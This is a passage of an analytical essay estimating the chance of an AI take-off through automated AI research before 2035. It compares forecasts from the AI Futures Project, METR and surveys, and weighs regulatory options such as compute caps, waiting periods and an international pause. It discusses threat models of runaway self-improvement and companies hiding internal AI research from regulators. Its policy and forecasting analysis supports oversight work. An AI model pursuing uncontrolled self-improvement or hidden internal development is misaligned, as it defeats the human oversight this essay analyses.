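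Some of the capability forecasts are still quite informative about a take-off. AI could hardly go from helping Anthropic's researchers in late 2026 to outperforming nearly every expert by the end of 2027 without one. A median forecast of 2050 for AGI is much less informative, because AI might take over AI research long before it could do every other office job.

Some critics don't offer a number. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that AI will affect society gradually, as other technologies have, unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He takes that possibility seriously, so he is forecasting what happens without a take-off. People who quote him as predicting that there won't be one overstate his claim.

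### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's November update relies heavily on a single estimate, that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues infer this from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have been 1.2 times the earlier one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The same method gives 1.6 for METR's more precise estimate of 1.9, and about 1.2 and 2.1 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

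If labour and computing power matter equally, AI has to make researchers almost three times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold on the same computers.

The group then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
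| Labour uplift | The productivity gain that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's AI keeps taking over research tasks as it has recently | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | some time in 2027 |
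| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's existing model is right, and AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The first three leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could be too slow. The second also relies on employees' estimates, which could make it too fast. Most of the methods draw on METR's assessment or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, all the methods could be wrong.

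The filtered model is a version of a three-stage computer simulation described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the first stage, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point the AI is a SAR. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Progress can then accelerate through better taste alone, if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

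Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so the group runs the simulation many times with different ones. In August, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's values, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. For the filtered version, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, and in half of those, SAR arrived by February 2027.

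This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and only its settings were wrong, but the surprise might mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. In the typical future that survived the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding that people at Anthropic still chose the questions, and with the human authors' rejection of both agents' work on unpublished research questions. If AI sped up research mainly by writing code and running experiments, the surviving futures have the right speed for the wrong reason, and their dates for SAR are too early.

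The filter also treats an uncertain measurement as if it were exact. Suppose you had given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance, and that METR's methods would produce its result half the time if the speed-up were real and a tenth of the time if it were smaller. The report should then raise your estimate to about 17%, which is still far from certainty. Kokotajlo's figure should be higher than that, because his 4% left out the chance that the model was too cautious. Even so, the surprising result is partly a reason to doubt the measurement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

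When the group also requires the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast dates get later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most simulations that only have to reach 1.7 in November.

In all of its November forecasts, the group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The forecasts describe what companies could do, and the group is urging them not to do it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published earlier in the year, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

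### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The November update reversed most of a revision the same group had made eleven months earlier. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland said in an interview that the group wanted to write a scenario that followed events all the way through because it had found no good ones (Filan 2026, AXRP episode 50).

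By the time the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, though it was never the group's average expectation. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

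In December 2025 the group published a new model with a median date of 2032 for fully automated coding, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, changed its views more than new evidence did. This is a reason to be cautious about such models, since a few changes to the equations moved the date by three to five years without any change in the world.

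With Lifland's own settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of automated coding, and a 30% chance that it would follow within one. His mid-2032 median and the 60% figure together imply about a 30% chance that automated coding would arrive by mid-2032 and then lead to superintelligence within three years. This is a rough estimate of how likely a take-off before 2035 looked to a well-informed forecaster at the end of 2025, although it omits take-offs that start later or develop more slowly.

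The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines only slightly but were more confident in them. By November, they expected SAR, a harder milestone than automated coding, to arrive before the date Kokotajlo had given in the spring for automated coding.

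Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, but a group that moves its dates back by several years and then forward again within a year can't have had strong evidence for those dates. Its distributions are more informative than its medians, and Lifland's 10% for mid-2027 is a better guide to what he believed in 2025 than his median of 2032.

Newspapers overstated the revisions. In a clarification copied on Longterm Wiki, the group says that The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent compared its old most likely date with its new median. These forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year comes well before the median. Someone could give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think AI would probably take longer.

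### Why the dates differ by decades

The most remarkable gap is between two medians in the same survey, by AI Impacts. The researchers' median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference probably means that people imagine different things when they think about tasks and about whole jobs. According to the AI Futures Project, the answers also changed considerably depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

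A definition that requires AI to beat professionals in every occupation also leads to later forecast dates, because AI must master even the hardest occupation. Suppose that by 2035 AI has a 98% chance of beating professionals in each of 100 occupations, and the chances are independent. The chance that it beats them in all 100 is only about 13%. The true chance would be higher, because progress in one job would usually come with progress in others. But a take-off requires AI to master only one occupation, AI research, and a survey about all occupations can't show when that will happen.

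The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 median also depends on most of its panellists agreeing that AGI existed before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The panel therefore gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of August 2028 for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", four years before their date for the first general system.

Alexander's forecasts put "powerful AI" in 2034, around 2038 or around 2044, depending on how the term is defined. His median for AGI is 2034. He thinks there is an even chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields would follow within four years of AGI, and an even chance that AI able to produce a century's worth of new technology in a single year would follow within ten. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows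 what happens when a company has far more AI talent than computers for it to use.

Results also depend on who agrees to take part. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who think a take-off is a silly idea are unlikely to publish on it or spend an hour discussing it. The interviews help explain how interested researchers reason, but they can't show what share of all researchers expect a take-off.

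Most participants described a similar path, on which AI first gets very good at coding and then gradually becomes an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see new models earlier, but they also have motives for believing that their work is historic. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less and less of the evidence they need.

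The interviewers also set an unusually low bar for AI that automates research. They asked about systems that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic already has such systems. Daniel Eth's earlier definition requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A researcher could consistently have predicted AI that meets the interviewers' definition for 2026 and AI that meets Eth's for 2040.

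Many of the forecasts with later dates are also older. AI Impacts surveyed academics in 2023, the 25 interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the expert panel answered several months before METR's report. Some respondents might give similar dates today.

### Putting the dispute into one number

The disagreements about methods, insights and feedback can all go into a single estimate:

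P(take-off before 2035) = P(current methods suffice) × P(take-off before 2035 if they do) + P(they don't suffice) × P(the new insight comes in time) × P(take-off before 2035 once it has come)

Here, current methods suffice if they can produce AI that does almost all AI research. The second factor covers both whether that happens soon enough and whether progress then speeds up sharply. To take some purely illustrative values, suppose there is an even chance that current methods suffice, a 70% chance of a take-off if they do, a 30% chance that a missing insight comes in time, and a 50% chance of a take-off after that. The total is

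0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 + 0.075 = 0.425

Only the first 0.35 is a take-off from fine-tuning current technology. The other 0.075 needs a new basic method first.

With these values, the date of the missing insight has little effect on the total. Doubling the chance that it comes in time, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the total from 0.425 to 0.5. Separately, raising the chance that current methods suffice from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the total to 0.59, and lowering the chance of a take-off if they do suffice from 0.7 to 0.4 brings it to 0.275.

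No forecaster has published values for all four factors. The ones below are also illustrations, which fit what people on each side have said and assume no deliberate slowdown:

| View | Current methods suffice | Take-off if they do | Insight in time | Take-off after the insight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental improvement is enough | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| AI needs a new insight | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
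| AI will automate research, but the feedback is weak | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 |

The first row resembles Kokotajlo's position. He told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He also expects this to remove limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data. The last row is close to the position of Erdil, who mainly doubts the software-only loop. That row's total is near the low end of the 25% to 45% that his three-year forecast implies if the yearly chance stays constant.

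The two sceptics reach similar totals, but the one in row 2 doubts that tuned language models can do research at all, while the one in row 3 expects them to do most of it. Different evidence should therefore change their minds. If AI began to choose research questions as well as people do, the sceptic in row 2 might raise the first factor from 0.1 to 0.8, which would lift the total from 0.16 to 0.58. The sceptic in row 3 already expected this and would hardly change their estimate. If an experiment on fixed hardware found that each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, the sceptic in row 3 might raise the chance of a take-off from 0.3 to 0.7, which would also give a total of 0.58. That result wouldn't change the row 2 sceptic's view of what language models lack.

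Someone who gives current methods only a 2% chance, and the missing insight a 5% chance of coming in time, still gets a total of about 4% if the other factors stay as they are in the second row. To get a much lower total, a sceptic would have to be almost certain about several separate questions.

The formula simplifies the dispute. Current methods might be enough to automate most of AI research but not the last tenth, and AI that falls short of full automation could still help people find the missing insight. The second possibility links the two halves of the formula, because evidence that current AI is useful in research should also raise the chance of finding the missing insight in time.

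### How earlier forecasts turned out

Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by estimating when computers would match the number of operations the human brain performs. The AI Futures Project considers the record of this method surprisingly good. But AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can confirm these predictions yet, and people remember them partly because they now look plausible. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999.

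The assumptions in more elaborate versions erred in the other direction, toward slow progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. A later model by Davidson, which added automated research, originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updated inputs move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed whether AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. One of them said it wouldn't be very surprising. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets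 a computer check each step. The two researchers were trying to make a bold forecast by extending existing trends, but their five-year window still seems to have been several years too long.

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt and METR's own staff had expected less acceleration than METR found, and that the AI Futures Project's August forecasts missed by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

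Forecasts that expected progress too soon tend to be about what AI can do without supervision in ordinary work. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic but concedes that it isn't yet true everywhere. Mowshowitz judges the prediction clearly wrong.

Naam finds a much larger error in *AI 2027*. According to new company figures, AI can complete 80% of real research tasks that take a human about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for faulty tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that combine capability scores with METR's time horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the time horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long. A factor of up to ten may arise because METR timed skilled programmers who didn't know the project, and an expert who does can work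 much faster. That still leaves *AI 2027* at least ten times too optimistic. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied, so the gap is widening.

Yet the AI-caused speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. AI can speed up research a great deal before it can work alone for a day, because people at AI companies break their work into short pieces, check the results and give the AI another piece. The speed-up therefore supports forecasts of assisted research, but those forecasts are a poor basis for inferring a take-off date. Full automation requires AI to manage without those people, and *AI 2027* overestimated its ability to do so.

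Some forecasts will soon be easier to judge. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%, using a more precise definition of powerful AI than Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that the people now warning about 2027 should lose only some credibility if the year passes without a take-off, since events come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time. He expects critics to call them discredited. How much credibility they should lose depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose one forecaster gives fully automated AI research a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about two to one, because they had given that outcome 95% and the first had given it 45%.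 If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by eleven to one.

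## How regulation would change the probability

Many of the earliest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Mowshowitz says that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments slowed or paused development. The length of the delay depends on which input to progress a rule restricts and how easily a company can replace that input with another.

### Caps and licences for large training runs

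In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect and count chips, and only a few firms can make them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. An early draft treaty described in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have banned developing any AI system that exceeded a set amount of computation.

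*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the effect of slower growth in computing power. Its model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which require computing power. Under this model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does METR's time horizon. But the model's assumptions exclude a take-off driven by software alone, which Forethought considers plausible, so the result is of little use in judging whether a cap on computing power would prevent one.

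A fixed cap on computation also gets weaker every year as software becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, after three years a company can do with the permitted computation what would once have taken 27 times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

Pre-training is only part of development. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly understates the delay. Presumably a company would spend the six weeks on experiments and post-training, then start the run with a better training recipe.

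Licensing would require companies to get permission rather than set a limit on quantity. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees, but thinks some decisions will inevitably be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option in which independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1% a month.

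Licensing could fail if regulators approve everything. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Licensing could also fail if regulators refuse the wrong applicants. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

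### Limits on AI research inside companies

Another approach is to cut the computing power that companies use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective limit would be about 10%.

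According to *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute*, a take-off would be about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) if a company had a tenth of the computing power for experiments, automated researchers and training. The rule on computing shares might slow it less, because companies already use part of their computing power to serve customers.

Companies would look for loopholes, such as having a customer use their model to generate training data and send it back, so that research looked like ordinary sales. The AI Futures Project would ban this and training on customers' data, and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. Requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers would amount to a pause. Even then, companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

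A more direct way to weaken the feedback loop is to keep the newest AI out of AI research. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. It could be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors.

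Lifland has modelled waiting periods of several lengths. These are his median estimates, and he stresses that the uncertainty is high:

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout a take-off | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer period assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

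Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If a take-off needed six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, the waits would delay it by at most 12 weeks. Lifland's estimates are lower still, probably because the previous model continues the research during each wait.

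A waiting period's big advantage over a cap on training is that it slows progress most when a take-off is most likely. Having to use an older model barely slows a company if AI adds little to the speed of research, but slows it a lot if each new model speeds up research a great deal. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt a take-off will accept the rule for that reason. But it is hard to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks an AI to speed up a data-processing program may be improving a product, the next training run or both.

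### Limits on algorithmic research

Governments could also forbid companies to publish certain methods, which would slow the spread of those methods to rivals and to other countries. But leading companies already keep their best methods secret, and a ban would do little to slow the company that discovered a method. It would also make progress harder for outsiders to see.

The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite. If companies had to publish their research, each would bear the full cost of a discovery but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have less reason to look for one. Within a single country, the group would require publication mainly for safety research, because publishing everything could help China. It recommends full openness only as part of an international agreement.

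A ban on certain research would go further, since it would directly reduce the supply of new algorithms, but it would be very hard to enforce. A data centre uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide, but researchers may need only a whiteboard and a few chips to develop a promising idea. Regulators would also have to tell forbidden research from ordinary computer science, and they could easily ban useful work and still miss the important discovery.

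### An internationally verified pause

A verified pause would stop large training runs and restrict research in every participating country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty of this kind. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The coalition would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using current AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent.

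An agreement would be easier to verify if countries prepared for it. They could modify data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project says that without such preparation, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips. Inspectors would also have to find "dark compute", meaning chips that the agreement doesn't cover or that a government has hidden.

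Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks a good pause could buy 20 to 50 years. He imagines something closer to slow, monitored progress than a complete stop, because he expects technology to advance until small groups outside American and Chinese control could race ahead. If the United States sought a deal to pause now, he thinks the talks would have a 15% chance of success. He sees about a 40% chance that a well-designed pause happens before AI could eliminate humanity with no plausible chance of people stopping it.

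The first reactions to Amodei's much milder proposal were not encouraging. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might shift dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Its author is still fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries.

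### Why fine-tuning is harder to regulate than scaling

Training a much bigger model requires tens of thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity, and it may take months. Each step of fine-tuning needs much less computing power, often less than 1% of what the original training took.

If a law required a licence for any training run above a set amount of computation, a company could train a base model just under the limit and then fine-tune it twenty times, using 1% as much computation each time. The total would exceed the limit by almost a fifth, but no single run would need a licence. The law could instead count all the computation that went into a model. Regulators would then have to decide whether to include failed experiments, or the computation behind a larger model whose answers were used to train the new one. Large-scale reinforcement learning is easier to catch because it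 can now use as much computation as pre-training.

Anyone can also fine-tune a model whose weights have been released, and no government can recall the copies. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. So if every large training run stopped tomorrow, many groups would still have a good base model to improve. But few of them could start a take-off, because running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers and their experiments would require a very large data centre. Released weights would help most in a country that had such data centres and had not joined the agreement.

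The third difficulty is that a company can improve a model and use it to do research without ever selling it. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast efficiency is improving, and perhaps requiring independent tests before internal use. A regulator that examined only commercial releases might not learn of a take-off until months after it began.

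All this favours rules on a company's total research computing, or on which models may do research, over rules on individual training runs. Rules on research would need inspectors inside the companies, whereas a regulator can learn a good deal about large training runs from chip sales and electricity use.

### If AI needs a new insight

If today's methods aren't enough for a take-off, a tight cap on large training runs might cause researchers to overlook a method that, like the transformer, shows most of its value in large runs. But if the missing method let AI learn from as few examples as a person does, it might also need far less computation. A cap designed for today's language models would then be much too high to prevent a take-off.

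Limits on automated research would slow AI's search for the insight, but people could keep looking. They could also keep looking for it during a pause on training, and companies might apply several years of ideas as soon as the pause ended. Only limits on the research itself would address this, and those are the hardest to enforce.

People who doubt current methods should also expect less from regulating them. Suppose a rule halves the chance of a take-off from current methods but doesn't affect the chance of one that follows a new insight. With the illustrative values used earlier, the total chance of a take-off falls from 80% to 42% for someone who thinks incremental improvement is enough, but only from 16% to 12.5% for someone who thinks a new insight is necessary.

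### How much time the proposals would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets out three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, then democratic countries and their companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make AI safer. He doesn't estimate how long the three steps would delay a take-off, and he says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

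In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone.

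The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American rules alone could delay development by at most a year or so, while an international agreement could delay it by years and possibly decades.

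Companies are unlikely to achieve much of this by acting alone. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez explains that if a company holds back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and best researchers. Every company might prefer a general slowdown but still not want to go first.

### From delay to probability

No forecaster seems to have published the probability of a take-off before 2035 both with and without a particular rule. Lifland comes closest by estimating delays to milestones, while Alexander estimates how likely a pause is and how long it might last.

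Suppose, for illustration, that in each year from 2027 to 2034 there is a 10% chance that a take-off will begin if none has begun already. The chance of eight years without one is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the chance of a take-off by the end of 2034 is 57%. If regulation imposed a complete stop for two years, a take-off could begin in only six of the eight years, and the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. A weaker rule that halved the yearly chance throughout would reduce it more, to 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%.

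The comparison changes over longer periods:

| Take-off by the end of | No rule | Two-year full stop | Yearly chance halved throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 57% | 47% | 34% |
| 2044 | 85% | 81% | 60% |
| 2060 | 97% | 97% | 83% |

The two-year stop makes a difference of ten percentage points by 2034 but almost none by 2060. It only postpones the risk, and unless something else changes, a take-off that is possible will eventually happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Alexander likewise thinks a pause would mostly delay the moment of greatest danger. A pause would change the eventual probability only if it led to something lasting, such as a permanent limit on automated research.

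Short delays would hardly change the chance of a take-off before 2035. A rule that delayed everything by two months would lower it from 57% to 56%, and a five-month delay would lower it to 55%. A rule's start date also matters. Halving the yearly chance from the start would reduce the overall chance to 34%, but halving it only from 2029 would reduce it to 40%.

Assuming the same chance of a take-off every year can be badly misleading when people expect one around a particular date. A two-year pause would delay a take-off from mid-2028 to mid-2030, which is still before 2035, but would delay one from mid-2033 to mid-2035, which is too late to count. Someone who expects a take-off in 2027 or 2028 should therefore expect a short pause to barely change the probability of one before 2035, however useful the extra time might be.

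The flat rate also gives the same yearly probability after a pause as before it, even though chips and ideas may have accumulated in the meantime.

### Would stored-up hardware cause a jump?

If factories kept making chips during a two-year pause, companies could start much larger training runs the day it ended. Critics of pauses call this pile-up of chips an overhang. If it doubled the yearly chance of a take-off to 20% for the first two years after the pause, before returning to 10%, the chance of a take-off by the end of 2034 would be 1 − 0.8² × 0.9⁴, or 58%, slightly higher than with no pause.

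AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, governments must lift the limit suddenly or companies must evade it. Second, progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Loosening the limit gradually would avoid the first condition. Catching up might take time, because companies couldn't have learned from models they didn't build.

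In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof objects that a pause may come at the wrong stage. Two years spent with fairly weak AI may help little if the critical capabilities then arrive all at once. He prefers adjustable limits on research computing and a tax on deployment that depends on a model's capabilities. A regulator could tighten the limits as AI approached the dangerous stage and loosen them slowly afterwards.

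An international pause carries the greatest risk of an overhang, because it could last longest. The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to dry tinder that could fuel a very fast take-off if the agreement collapsed. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the countries make sure they can destroy one another's computing power if that happens. This threat may deter cheating, but the need for it also shows how dangerous an unstable pause could be.

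### Would development move to other countries?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would find it harder to carry on if the United States slowed down alone, because they get much of their progress by following American companies. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and can buy training environments cheaply once the leaders have paid for the first versions. China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

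The larger figure starts from an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. By that rule, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half of their research computing and about eleven if they gave up nine-tenths. They would regain some of that lead because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

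If American companies stopped, the probability of a take-off anywhere in the world would depend on how soon somebody else could start one. Suppose they stopped permanently and the only effect was to delay a take-off by one year, the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. With the illustrative yearly chance of 10%, the probability by the end of 2034 would fall from 57% to 52%. This supports the objection, since a purely American rule can't keep the probability low for long unless China also slows down.

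Racing ahead doesn't necessarily stop China from getting the AI either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a SAR soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A slower company would have more time to improve its security. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for China to take the lead while American companies slowed down.

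### Would development go secret?

A rule might also encourage companies to hide their most advanced work. They could describe research as product development or delay the evaluation that would bring a new model under the rule. The usual answer is to embed evaluators in the companies. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

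The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. Between countries, it would add devices that monitor data-centre traffic. A hidden project would have to do without most of the world's chips, which would slow a take-off even if it didn't prevent one. But as algorithms improved, a hidden project would need fewer chips, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller projects.

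### What would a slowdown cost?

Regulation that delays AI could do a lot of harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and more people would die if those cures were delayed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says delay could also mean losing faster economic growth and new technologies.

Rodriguez replies in the 80,000 Hours piece that people could keep using today's models and finding new applications for them while companies stopped building stronger ones. IFP would slow automated research only once it passed a threshold for severe risk, and would then encourage companies to move computing power to applications or safety work. This would preserve many of AI's benefits, but not those that require more capable AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more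 good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research never became dangerous.

A long pause would also be risky, because the world would lack technology that might protect it. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. He still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worth it, and considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

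## What the rules and pauses of 2026 restrict

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't limit how fast a company may improve its models. They require companies to assess risks and report on them, and the European Union can also take a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to halt some training in 2026, and each decided when to start again.

A rule would slow a take-off that came from improving existing models only if it limited post-training or the use of AI to do research inside the company. The laws cover both, but mostly by requiring paperwork.

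### The European Union's AI Act

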